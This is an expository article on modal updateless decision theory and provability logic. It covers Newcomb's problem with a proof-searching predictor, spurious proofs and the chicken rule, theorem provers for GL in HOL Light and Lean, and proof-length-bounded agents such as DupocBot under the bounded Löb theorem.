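The evaluator for matches between modal agents can also work out what a decision theory chooses with only one player, using formulas that describe the player's environment in place of the opponent's formulas. Vladimir Slepnev made this possible by restating a proof-based form of updateless decision theory (UDT) in provability logic, as modal UDT. *A primer on provability logic* left open whether the techniques in Barasz and Herreshoff's program would also work for modal UDT. In February 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) extended the program to modal UDT and ran it on a version of Newcomb's problem.

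### Turning a decision problem into formulas

*From halting oracles to modal logic* starts with two short programs. The universe program U returns 10 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent program A can query an oracle to check whether PA proves a given sentence. It takes action 1 if PA proves "if A takes action 1, then U returns 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

Let a stand for "A takes action 1" and u for "U returns 10". PA can prove u ↔ a and a ↔ □(a → u) from the source code of the two programs. Substituting the first into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, □(a → a) is true, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

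The universe program can run the agent and use its output, so a may appear outside a box in the universe's formula. The agent can't also run the universe, because then neither program would finish. It can only reason about the universe, so u must appear inside a box in the agent's formula. The combined equation is therefore fully modalized and has exactly one solution.

With more actions and outcomes, each has its own variable. Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ means that outcome j occurs, with outcomes numbered from best to worst. A decision problem is a list of formulas that define each Uⱼ in terms of the actions. A decision theory is a list of fully modalized formulas that define each Aᵢ in terms of the outcomes. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true.

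### The search and its code

Modal UDT needs an order for the actions, a default action, and a proof system PA+ℓ. It then works as follows.

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in order.
3. If PA+ℓ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ for the current action and outcome, take that action and stop.
4. If every test fails, take the default action.

With PA as the proof system, each test is the formula □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ). With PA+ℓ, it is □(¬□ˡ⊥ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)). The formula for an action is true when one of its tests passes and every earlier test in the search fails. The default action's formula is also true when all tests fail.

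Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies this search to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same agent. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The search first looks for an action that provably yields 3 and finds none, because the copies always act alike. It then looks for an action that provably yields 2 and finds cooperation, so the agent cooperates.

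Fallenstein and Soares's Haskell definition of modal UDT has four lines of code and a type signature, which declares that the program can list the actions and outcomes in order.

| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `udt level univ dflt = modalProgram dflt $` | Defines modal UDT from three inputs: the number ℓ in PA+ℓ, the decision problem, and the default action to use if the search fails |
| `mFor $ \a ->` | Goes through the outcomes, calling the current one `a` |
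| `mFor $ \b ->` | Goes through the actions for that outcome, calling the current one `b` |
| `mIf (boxk level (Var b %> univ a)) (mReturn b)` | Returns action `b` if PA+ℓ proves that taking `b` implies outcome `a` |

In the last line, `Var b` is the statement that the agent takes action `b`, `univ a` is the problem's formula for outcome `a`, and `%>` is implication. Running the definition only builds the modal formulas, although it looks like a program that searches for proofs. The evaluator then computes the formulas' values world by world. The definition is short, so it is easy to change a line and see how a variant of the theory behaves.

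### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

Fallenstein and Soares tested the program on a predictor that fills the closed box if and only if PA proves that the agent will one-box (take only that box) rather than two-box (take both). If a means "the agent one-boxes", the closed box is full exactly when □a holds. The four possible payoffs give eight tests, which simplify as follows.

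| Payoff | When it occurs | Test for one-boxing | Test for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | ¬a ∧ □a | □¬a | □(a ∨ □a) |
| $1,000,000 | a ∧ □a | □(a → □a) | □a |
| $1,000 | ¬a ∧ ¬□a | □¬a | □(a ∨ ¬□a) |
| $0 | a ∧ ¬□a | □(a → ¬□a) | □a |

For example, an agent can get $1,001,000 only by two-boxing, so PA proves "one-boxing yields $1,001,000" only if it proves that the agent does not one-box, a test written as □¬a.

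The next table shows a calculation done by hand rather than with the program. The agent uses PA, and one-boxing is first in its list of actions.

| World | First test that passes | Action | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
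| 3 | one-boxing yields $1,000,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

At world 0 every statement of the form □φ is true, so the first test passes and the agent one-boxes. At world 1, □¬a is false because the agent one-boxed at world 0. The closed box was full at world 0, so a ∨ □a holds there and the agent two-boxes. It two-boxes again at world 2, but the closed box is now empty, since □a is false when the agent did not one-box at world 1. At world 3 the test for two-boxing fails because a ∨ □a is false at world 2. The agent has one-boxed only at world 0, where the closed box was full, so the test "one-boxing yields $1,000,000" passes, and the agent one-boxes and finds the closed box empty.

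By world 4, the agent has taken each action once with the closed box full and once with it empty. Neither action implies a single payoff, so every test fails. A test that fails at one world also fails at every higher world, so the agent takes its default action from world 4 on.

The default makes little difference to the result. The agent two-boxes at world 1, so PA cannot prove that it one-boxes, and the closed box stays empty. The agent earns $1,000 if its default is to two-box and nothing if it is to one-box. A program that one-boxes without reasoning earns $1,000,000, because PA can prove that it one-boxes. Modal UDT therefore fails at the problem that philosophers often use to motivate updateless reasoning.

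Fallenstein and Soares's program also computed that the agent takes its default action. The two had earlier worked out a different answer on a whiteboard and believed they had proved it. When the program's output contradicted their proof, they rechecked the proof and found an error. The corrected proof agreed with the program. They had written the code quickly, did not guarantee that it was correct, and asked readers to check it.

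The worked calculation supports their result for an agent that has one-boxing first in its list. The opposite order gives a different answer.

| World | First test that passes | Action | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-box | empty | $1,000 |
| 2 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-box | empty | $0 |
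| 3 and above | one-boxing yields $0 | one-box | empty | $0 |

Here the agent one-boxes only at worlds where the closed box is empty, so PA proves that one-boxing yields $0. PA proves no payoff for two-boxing, which yields $1,001,000 at world 0 and $1,000 at world 1. The search accepts any provable payoff before using the default, so the agent one-boxes even though it can prove that this yields $0.

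A stronger proof system does not help. If the agent uses PA+1 and has one-boxing first, the first table gains a row at the top in which the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. The remaining rows move down by one world, and the agent still takes its default action.

The trouble arises because the predictor looks for a proof. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the universe program instead runs the agent and fills the closed box if the agent one-boxes. PA can then prove from the universe's code alone that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Modal UDT one-boxes at world 0, two-boxes at world 1, and one-boxes from world 2 on, so it gets the $1,000,000. With "cooperate" in place of "one-box", the same equations describe the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent.

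### Proofs about actions the agent does not take

A false statement implies everything, so if PA proves that an agent won't take some action, it also proves that the action would lead to every outcome, from the best to the worst.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead the search. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and an agent's code always returns Low. If we use the search to find what this agent should have done, and Med comes before High in the list, it returns Med. PA proves that the agent does not take Med, so it also proves that taking Med would yield 3.

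Worse, an agent that searches for proofs about itself might find a proof that a good action has a terrible payoff, and avoid the action for that reason. The proof would then be valid, because the agent never takes the action. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* illustrates this with an agent that receives a proof as input and, if the proof is valid, takes the action it recommends. A malicious proof searcher can mislead this agent using only valid proofs. The post credits Fallenstein with noticing the problem first.

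*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* prevents this with a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once, which makes the proved statement false. So if PA proves only true sentences, no such proof exists and the agent's reasoning about payoffs is safe.

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but searching from the best outcome down has much the same effect. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action i. Then PA also proves that action i leads to the best outcome, so the search must stop while it is still testing the best outcome. It cannot stop at action i, because the agent would then take an action that PA proves it does not take. It must stop at an earlier action that provably leads to the best outcome, and since PA proves only truths,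 the agent gets that outcome. So either there are no misleading proofs or the agent gets the best outcome anyway. World 0 of the first Newcomb table shows the chicken rule, where the agent one-boxes because □¬a is true.

MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a proof by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that, for a class of simple agents in a predictable universe, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. The proof came with a method for predicting what these agents do. A later, more general version applies whenever Peano arithmetic can prove the payoff of each action.

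1. Pretend that PA proves every claim about every action's payoff, and see which action the agent would take.
2. For that action only, replace the pretended claims with the true one, and see which action the agent would take now.
3. Repeat step 2 until an action comes up for the second time. The agent takes that action.

In the version of Newcomb's problem where the universe runs the agent, the sequence is one-box, two-box, one-box, which matches worlds 0 to 2. With n actions, the method needs at most n + 1 rounds, even if there are infinitely many possible payoffs. The method does not apply to the version with a proof-searching predictor, because PA cannot prove the payoff of each action in that version.

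### When modal UDT is optimal

Action order and proof strength can matter even without a predictor. In one example, an agent must bet on whether PA is consistent, and wins if it is right. A worked calculation contradicts the natural expectation that modal UDT with PA would prove nothing about either bet and take its default. The rows below show the calculation when "consistent" comes first in the list of actions.

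| World | Is PA consistent, according to this world? | Bet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | consistent | loses |
| 1 | yes | inconsistent | loses |
| 2 | yes | consistent | wins |
| 3 and above | yes | inconsistent | loses |

The agent bets on inconsistency only at worlds where that bet loses, so PA proves that this bet loses. Betting on consistency loses at world 0 and wins at world 2, so PA proves neither result. The agent chooses the bet that PA proves will lose. If the list is reversed, the agent wins, but only because of the order. With PA+1, it wins in either order.

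Fallenstein proved that for every "provably extensional" problem, there are true axioms that let modal UDT get the best outcome available. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This formalizes the idea that the outcome of a fair problem depends only on what an agent does, not on how it decides. Any problem in which the agent's action appears only outside boxes meets the condition. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had already proved a more complicated version for agents with a limit on proof length.

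*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger theorem. For any rival decision theory and any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if its proof system can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. According to a comment on the post, the proof system doesn't need axioms designed for each problem, because PA+n is enough if n is large enough.

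1. The rival's action i and outcome j are given by variable-free formulas. On the chain of worlds these formulas eventually settle, so some PA+n proves that the rival takes action i and gets outcome j.
2. By extensionality, PA+n also proves that modal UDT would get outcome j if it took action i.
3. The search therefore stops at action i and outcome j, if it has not stopped earlier.
4. If it stops earlier, it has found an action that provably leads to an outcome at least as good. The axioms of PA+n are true, so the agent gets that outcome.

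The rivals include agents that always take the same action, so modal UDT with a large enough n gets the best outcome any action can yield.

### Problems built to defeat it

In the theorem, n can depend on the problem, and no single n is enough for every problem. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone argued that every decision theory does badly on some fair problem, and Fallenstein formalized the argument in modal logic. In the "evil" problem for a theory T, an agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action T takes in this problem, and the best outcome if it takes a different one. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome, and the problem is provably extensional.

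In the evil problem for modal UDT with PA and two actions, a worked calculation shows that the agent takes action 1 at world 0, action 2 at world 1, and action 1 from world 2 on. PA+2 can therefore prove what the agent does. Modal UDT with PA+2 takes action 2 on this problem and gets the best outcome, but it has an evil problem of its own, and so on. One reply is that these problems do not reveal a mistake in the theory, because the stronger agent wins only by settling a question slightly too hard for the weaker one, which would do just as well if told the answer.

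Problems with a proof-searching predictor are harder to excuse. They put the agent's action inside a box, so the optimality theorem does not apply. Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff found two such problems and showed that no modal decision theory can win both. In the first, an agent wins if PA proves that it takes action 1. In the second, it wins if PA proves that it takes action 2. An agent that always takes the required action can win either problem. But all boxes are true at world 0, so a given theory takes the same action there in both problems. If that is action 1, PA cannot prove in the second problem that the agent takes action 2, and if it is action 2, PA cannot prove in the first that the agent takes action 1. Using PA+k for the predictor does not help, because its boxes are true at every world up to k in both problems. The theory therefore still takes the same action in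 both at world k, the first world that counts for the prediction.

Another of Fallenstein's problems shows that the agent can lose even when its reasoning appears correct. In dollar terms, action 2 always pays $5, and action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that always takes action 1 gets $10, but modal UDT with PA takes action 2. It takes action 1 only in world 0, where every statement of the form "PA proves X" is true. That includes "PA proves that the agent does not take action 1", so action 1 pays nothing there. PA therefore proves that taking action 1 yields $0. With PA+1, the agent disregards world 0 and gets the $10, but it fails in the same way if the problem also uses PA+1.

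*Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a test for when such reasoning can be trusted. Under this test, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. If PA does not single out one outcome for an action, the definition gives no answer. This happens for both actions in Newcomb's problem with the proof-searching predictor when one-boxing comes first, and the lack of an answer correctly indicates a problem. Whenever the definition gives an answer for every action, modal UDT picks the action with the best outcome.

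The $5 and $10 problem passes the test. PA proves that action 1 yields $0 and action 2 yields $5, and it does not prove that the agent avoids either action, so taking the $5 is optimal by this standard. But the statement about action 1 is true only because the agent never takes that action in reality. In the worlds where the agent does take it, the facts about what PA can prove differ from the real ones. The post warned that its definition would sometimes give an intuitively wrong answer. Modal UDT evaluates the actions it rejects by what happens at low worlds, and a problem that mentions proofs about the agent can make those worlds unrepresentative.

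One proposed repair, called escalating modal UDT, moves to the next stronger system after each failed search. Later searches can then prove that the earlier ones failed, which ordinary modal UDT often cannot do. In Newcomb's problem with the PA predictor and one-boxing first, a worked calculation shows that this agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, whatever its default. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers predictors that use a stronger system than any the agent reaches. It describes one universe where such a predictor still fails to predict the agent, and another where an agent that always takes the same action does better than escalating modal UDT.

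### The cost of more actions and observations

With n actions and m outcomes, modal UDT needs at most n × m provability tests. The number of worlds before the values settle is at most the number of distinct boxes, including any in the problem and the proof system. Newcomb's problem has eight tests but only six distinct boxes, and its values settle by world 4. The first translation in *From halting oracles to modal logic* takes far more computation because it lists every combination of passed and failed tests. There are 2ⁿᵐ of these, or 256 for Newcomb's problem. Searching from the best outcome down avoids listing them because only the first success matters.

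Observations are a bigger obstacle. UDT chooses among whole policies, and the search has to treat each policy as a separate action. With n actions and j possible observations, there are nʲ policies. Two actions and ten observations give 1,024 policies, so a problem with four outcomes needs 4,096 tests. With thirty observations there are more than a billion policies. The evaluator's running time is polynomial in the length of its formulas, but that length grows exponentially with the number of observations.

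Chance events also add tests. Modal UDT has no probabilities, unlike calculators for causal and evidential decision theory. A programmer can treat each possible expected payoff as an outcome, but each policy then needs a separate test for every distinct value. PA must also be able to prove the exact value. Soares and Fallenstein say that in uncertain environments, the search may find no proof to act on.

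## General theorem provers for provability logic

The evaluators described so far handle one match or decision problem at a time, because they require equations that fix every variable's value. A claim about every opponent leaves a variable free. For example, let q be the statement that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates exactly when □q holds, so it is unexploitable if □q → q is true whatever sentence q stands for. Testing such a formula requires a prover that handles all of GL.

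### Provable in PA, or only true

GL does not prove □q → q, because PA cannot prove every instance of it. But unexploitability only requires the instances to be true. Solovay showed that the logic S proves exactly the formulas whose instances are all true. S has all the theorems of GL plus □A → A for every A, but it lacks the rule for putting a box in front of any theorem.

A prover for GL can also answer questions about S. S proves a formula A exactly when GL proves that the conjunction of □B → B, for every boxed subformula □B of A, implies A. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked this reduction in Lean, a proof assistant, which accepts a mathematical proof only after checking every step.

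For FairBot, the formula to test becomes (□q → q) → (□q → q), which is a tautology. The double-box agent cooperates if □□q holds, so the claim that it is unexploitable is □□q → q. This follows from the assumptions □□q → □q and □q → q.

A prover can also test whether two definitions describe the same agent. For example, FairBot's usual condition and the one based on Payor's lemma do. A prover can confirm that they agree against every opponent by showing that GL proves ⊡(p ↔ □(□p → q)) → (p ↔ □q), where ⊡A is again short for A ∧ □A.

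### Searching for a countermodel

A finite model for GL has finitely many worlds and a relation that places some worlds below others. No world is below itself, and if z is below y and y is below x, then z is below x. □A holds at a world exactly when A holds at every world below it. GL proves a formula exactly when the formula holds at every world of every such model, whatever truth values the variables take at each world.

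Unlike the chain, these models can branch. The formula □(⊡p → q) ∨ □(⊡q → p) is true at every world of any chain. It can be false only if there is a world y where p and □p are true and q is false, and a world z where q and □q are true and p is false. Neither can be below the other, so they must be on separate branches. A program that checked only chains would wrongly accept this formula as a theorem.

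A labelled prover starts from the assumption that the formula is false at some world w and derives what else would have to hold. It labels every statement with the world the statement concerns. The rules below are those of Sara Negri's calculus G3KGL, stated in words.

1. Break up connectives at each world. If A ∧ B is true at x, both parts are true there. If A → B is true at x, split the search into one branch where A is false at x and one where B is true at x.
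2. If □A is true at x, then A is true at every world below x.
3. If □A is false at x, add a new world y below x where A is false and □A is true.
4. If z is below y and y is below x, record that z is below x.
5. Close a branch if it makes a formula both true and false at one world, makes ⊥ true, or puts a world below itself.

If every branch closes, no countermodel exists, so GL proves the formula. If a branch stays open and no rule adds anything new to it, the worlds on that branch form a countermodel.

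The third rule is specific to GL. In other modal logics, a false □A only yields a world y where A is false. In a finite GL model, we can choose y to be a lowest world where A fails, so A holds everywhere below y and □A is true at y. This choice also makes the search stop, because a branch closes at once if the same false box appears again further down. No path therefore needs more than one new world per box.

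Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, takes four steps.

1. Suppose the axiom is false at w. Then □(□p → p) is true at w and □p is false at w.
2. The false box adds a world y below w where p is false and □p is true.
3. The true box at w makes □p → p true at y.
4. This implication splits the search. On one branch □p is false at y, and on the other p is true at y. Both contradict line 2, so both branches close.

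Without the extra fact that □p is true at y, the first branch would stay open. It would need another world below y where p is false, then another below that, and so on without end.

A failed proof search can be just as informative as a successful one. The mirror image of FairBot, with no limit on proof length, cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects (¬□¬q). To test whether it is unexploitable, we ask whether GL proves ¬□¬q → q from the assumption □¬q → ¬q. The search starts by supposing that ¬□¬q → q is false at a world w. Then □¬q and q are both false at w, and the false box adds a world y below w where q and □¬q are both true. No rule adds anything further, so the search ends without a proof and the agent is exploitable.

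The countermodel also describes an opponent that exploits the mirror agent. In it, q is true at the bottom world and false above it, just as □⊥ is on the chain. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent will defect, but PA cannot prove this, so the mirror agent cooperates. FairBot is such an opponent, because it cooperates with the mirror agent exactly when □⊥ holds. Solovay's construction turns countermodels in general into sentences of arithmetic, though the sentences need not be this simple.

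### A prover inside HOL Light

HOL Light is a proof assistant with a very small core. It has ten primitive inference rules (Perini Brogi 2023, *Theorem provers within theorem provers*), and every theorem must be derived from them and a few axioms.

*A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Perini Brogi, 2021) presents a HOL Light proof that GL derives every formula that holds in all of GL's finite models. The proof adapts a method from George Boolos's 1995 textbook and builds a separate finite model to refute each unprovable formula. The worlds of each model are consistent lists of the formula's subformulas and their negations. For many modal logics, a single infinite model can refute every unprovable formula, but this method fails for GL because an infinite set of formulas can be unsatisfiable even when every finite subset is satisfiable.

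In principle, this theorem already gives a decision procedure, because a formula of size n only needs to be tested on models with up to 2ⁿ worlds. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) first tried a shortcut: they applied the completeness theorem and passed the resulting statement about models to HOL Light's general-purpose automation. This proved □(p ↔ q) → (□p ↔ □q), which had taken ten lines by hand, but failed on □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, one of the simplest instances of Löb's axiom.

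They then programmed the search in Negri's calculus. HOL Light could already express "A holds at world x of this model", so they used that statement to represent each labelled formula. They wrote each rule as a tactic, a small program that replaces a goal with simpler goals in a way the core can check. The search adds a new world only after applying the other rules.

As a first test, the prover reproved all 56 GL lemmas that Maggesi and Perini Brogi had previously derived by hand from the axioms, in about 3.5 seconds. It also proved the formal version of Gödel's second theorem, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, and the claim that a sentence asserting its own unprovability is undecidable if PA does not prove its own inconsistency. Maggesi and Perini Brogi call the prototype slightly naive about efficiency and point to an older GL prover by Rajeev Goré and Jack Kelly that was designed with more attention to efficiency.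 The test formulas are short, like those of the agents in the literature, so the times give little indication of how the prover would perform on long formulas such as those of modal UDT with many actions.

In *A Modular Framework for Proof-Search via Formalised Modal Completeness in HOL Light*, Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi extended the work to seven modal logics in a library called HOLMS, and reported a substantially faster search for GL. One of their examples is □¬□¬a → □b, which means that if PA proves that some sentence is consistent with PA, then PA proves everything. For the mirror image of FairBot, the claim that it cooperates always amounts to a claim that some sentence is consistent with PA. So if PA is consistent, it never proves that this agent cooperates with anyone, and FairBot defects against the agent.

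### What the checking guarantees

When HOL Light returns a theorem, the formula is a theorem of GL, provided that HOL Light's small core is sound. A bug in the search code can make the search fail or run forever, but it cannot produce a false theorem. A hand-written evaluator lacks this protection. If the program that Fallenstein and Soares wrote for modal UDT updated boxes incorrectly, it would print a wrong action with no sign of the error.

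The 2022 prover gave a weaker guarantee for negative answers. When a search failed, it printed the facts from which a user could build a countermodel, but the claim that the formula was not a theorem depended on Negri's written proof and on the code following her method correctly. HOLMS removes this dependence by having HOL Light prove that the proposed countermodel has the right structure and makes the formula false. This check can be slow because it has to confirm the ordering for every triple of worlds.

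Checking a proof also does not verify the translation from an agent to a formula. Someone who wrote both of PrudentBot's conditions with PA, instead of using PA+1 for the second, would get correct theorems about an agent that defects against itself. The HOL Light work also covers only modal logic, so to conclude anything about what PA proves, a user still needs the link between GL and arithmetic, which is proved in the literature but not in these provers.

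### Which questions are hard

As Pakhomov's summary of the complexity results showed, a single free variable is enough to turn a polynomial-time problem into a PSPACE-complete one.

The rule for false boxes explains why polynomial memory is enough. A countermodel may need exponentially many worlds, but the number of boxes limits the length of any path through it. A search can therefore examine one path at a time without storing the others. Maggesi and Perini Brogi point out that testing all models with up to 2ⁿ worlds would take exponential memory, and that labelled calculi often fall far short of the best possible bounds.

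| Question | What a machine has to decide | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does PrudentBot cooperate with FairBot? | The value of p, when equations fix every variable | Polynomial time |
| Can any opponent exploit PrudentBot? | Whether □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) → q is true for all q and r | PSPACE-complete for formulas of this kind |
| Do FairBot's two definitions agree? | Whether GL proves ⊡(p ↔ □(□p → q)) → (p ↔ □q) | PSPACE-complete for formulas of this kind |
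| Does every rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperate with CooperateBot? | A claim about every formula φ that could define an agent | No single GL formula expresses it |

The difference in difficulty matters less for the agents in the literature, because their formulas give a general prover little to search. FairBot's formula has one box and PrudentBot's has three.

A general prover can also work out the result of a single match, but less conveniently than the chain of worlds. For FairBot against itself, GL proves ⊡(p ↔ □p) → p. For FairBot against DefectBot, GL does not prove ⊡(p ↔ □⊥) → ¬p, because PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects. The user has to add the assumption ¬□⊥ or use the reduction from S, which adds it automatically, while the chain of worlds needs neither step.

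A prover can't settle claims about a whole class of agents, as in the last row, unless the class is small enough to list. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* had hoped for a way to enumerate non-equivalent agents, ordered by how deeply their boxes are nested. This is easy for rank-0 agents, which have no nested boxes. Such an agent can respond only to whether □Q and □¬Q hold, where Q is the statement that the opponent cooperates. There are four cases and so 2⁴ = 16 agents. A prover could test each one and would find the four unexploitable agents that the commenter listed.

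This approach is impractical with one more level of nesting. By a hand count, an agent with boxes nested two deep can distinguish 85 cases, so there are 2⁸⁵ such agents, or about 4 × 10²⁵. Proving results about all of them requires a general argument, which a proof assistant can check but a decision procedure for GL cannot find.

### Provability logic and modal agents in Lean

*Foundation*, a Lean library by Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi, links provability logic to arithmetic, which the HOL Light work does not do. It contains proofs of Löb's theorem and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier computer-checked proof of the incompleteness theorems carried out entirely within arithmetic. In April 2025 they completed a proof of Solovay's theorem for GL, and they know of no earlier computer-checked proof of that theorem either. The work on provability logic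 is in a companion package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*.

The two packages cover most of the theory behind the evaluator for modal agents. They contain theorems that GL is exactly the provability logic of PA and that several definitions of GL are equivalent, such as those by axioms, by proof search with labels, and by truth in all finite models. They also include the fixed-point theorem, but its uniqueness half is stated for modal formulas, not in the arithmetical version that a match requires.

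The Lean work proves results about GL but does not offer a prover that users can run on a new formula. It can compute fixed points from a proof in the calculus, but the user has to enter that proof by hand. Saitou and Noguchi also formalized Negri's labelled search and compared their version with the one in HOL Light. Lean accepts the definition of a search only with a proof that the search always stops, so their version includes a formal proof of this. However, the way they had to write that proof prevents them from using the search as a tactic. The HOL Light prover proves new theorems automatically, but the argument that it always stops is on paper rather than formalized.

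The ModalAgents part of A. M. Berns's Lean library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, with a box that means provability by a proof of any length. Duclaux and colleagues, who built their own work with proof lengths on *Foundation*, describe ModalAgents as the closest earlier project and note that it has no evaluator. Users can state and prove results about modal agents in it, but they have to prove the outcome of a new match themselves or compute it elsewhere. To compute outcomes and prove them in one system, someone would have to program the chain of worlds in Lean and prove once that its last row gives the true actions. Every outcome computed this way would then come with a proof.

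## Agents with a limited proof budget

The evaluators and provers for GL put no limit on the length of a proof, but a program that has to act needs such a limit. This limit is the program's proof budget, k, counted in symbols. The notation □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

With a budget of k symbols, every proof search ends, because only finitely many texts are that short. FairBot with a budget can therefore play in a program game, where every program must halt, but its action now depends on how long the proofs are.

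### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues defined two families of programs, with one member of each for every budget k.

| Program | Searches for a proof of at most k symbols that | If it finds one | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation" | the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k) | cooperates | defects |
| CupodBot(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection" | the opponent defects against CupodBot(k) | defects | cooperates |

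DupocBot is FairBot with a proof budget of k. CupodBot also has a proof budget of k, but it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If the proof system proves only true sentences, then for every k, DupocBot is unexploitable, like FairBot, and CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

Most other outcomes depend on k. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot against DefectBot. No proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 characters, so CupodBot(10) finds none and cooperates. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects. When k is too small to hold even the statement to be proved, DupocBot defects against every opponent and CupodBot cooperates with every opponent.

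Even with a large budget, DupocBot defects against some opponents that cooperate, because proving their cooperation takes more than k symbols. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it rewards opponents that are easy to verify and withholds cooperation from programs whose code is too tangled to analyse. With a large budget, DupocBot still cooperates with a broad class of opponents, roughly those that always cooperate with any agent whose own cooperation is easy to verify.

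### Why nobody runs the search

The code in Critch and colleagues' paper checks every string of printable characters, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a proof. Python counts 100 characters as printable, so there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, strings of ten characters. A computer that checked a billion strings a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all, and none would be long enough to prove that DefectBot defects. Each additional character multiplies the time by 100.

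A better search order helps only when there is a proof to find. If two DupocBots happened to try the right proof first, they would both stop in a fraction of a second and cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots using a proof assistant's search heuristics could find their proof on an ordinary computer, and they pose this as an open problem. When there is no proof, as in DupocBot's match with DefectBot, a program that checks candidates one at a time has to reject all of them before it can give up, whatever order it uses.

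Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the search will return instead of running the programs. They can do this because the search is finite, so its result is a definite mathematical fact. DupocBot's budget limits the proofs it can search, but does not limit the proofs that people write about it. A proof of a few lines can show that a search will find nothing, even if the search itself would take longer than the age of the universe.

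### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Let p[k] be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", and let □ₖp[k] mean that p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. If such a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate. So □ₖp[k] → p[k], and this is provable from the code for all k at once. This resembles the assumption of Löb's theorem, except that □ₖ limits the length of the proof. The usual proof of Löb's theorem joins several proofs into longer ones, and the final proof might have more than k symbols, in which case DupocBot(k) would never find it.

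Critch (2016) proved the bounded Löb theorem, a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, and published it in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). The form needed here is as follows. Suppose that the proof system proves □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all k above some k₁. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that for every k above k₂, p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

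DupocBot therefore cooperates with itself for all large k. Two such DupocBots also form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player who switches programs could get 3 only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, which never happens.

Critch and colleagues list four properties that the proof system should have for this theorem.

1. It can express every computable function.
2. It can write the number k in about log k characters.
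3. It allows abbreviations inside a proof.
4. Checking a proof is cheap: for any proof of n characters, the system has a proof of at most e × n characters that the original proof is valid, where e is a constant.

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem, with a second length m much smaller than k, such as (log k)². By the diagonal lemma, some sentence ψ[k] is provably equivalent to □ₘψ[k] → p[k].

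1. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of at most m symbols. A few more lines turn it into a proof of □ₘψ[k] → p[k].
2. By property 4, the system also has a proof of □ₘψ[k], whose length is at most a multiple of m.
3. Joining the two gives a proof of p[k]. Since m is so much smaller than k, this proof has at most k symbols when k is large. Therefore □ₘψ[k] → □ₖp[k].
4. By assumption, □ₖp[k] → p[k]. So □ₘψ[k] → p[k], which is equivalent to ψ[k].
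5. Steps 1 to 4 make up a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ[k] holds for all large k. Putting in a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, by property 2. For large k, then, ψ[k] has a proof of at most m symbols.
6. By step 3, p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

The theorem needs k to be a variable. For any single k, the system can prove or disprove p[k] by brute force. The theorem is informative because it shows that the proof is short, and the comparison between log k, m and k only works as k grows.

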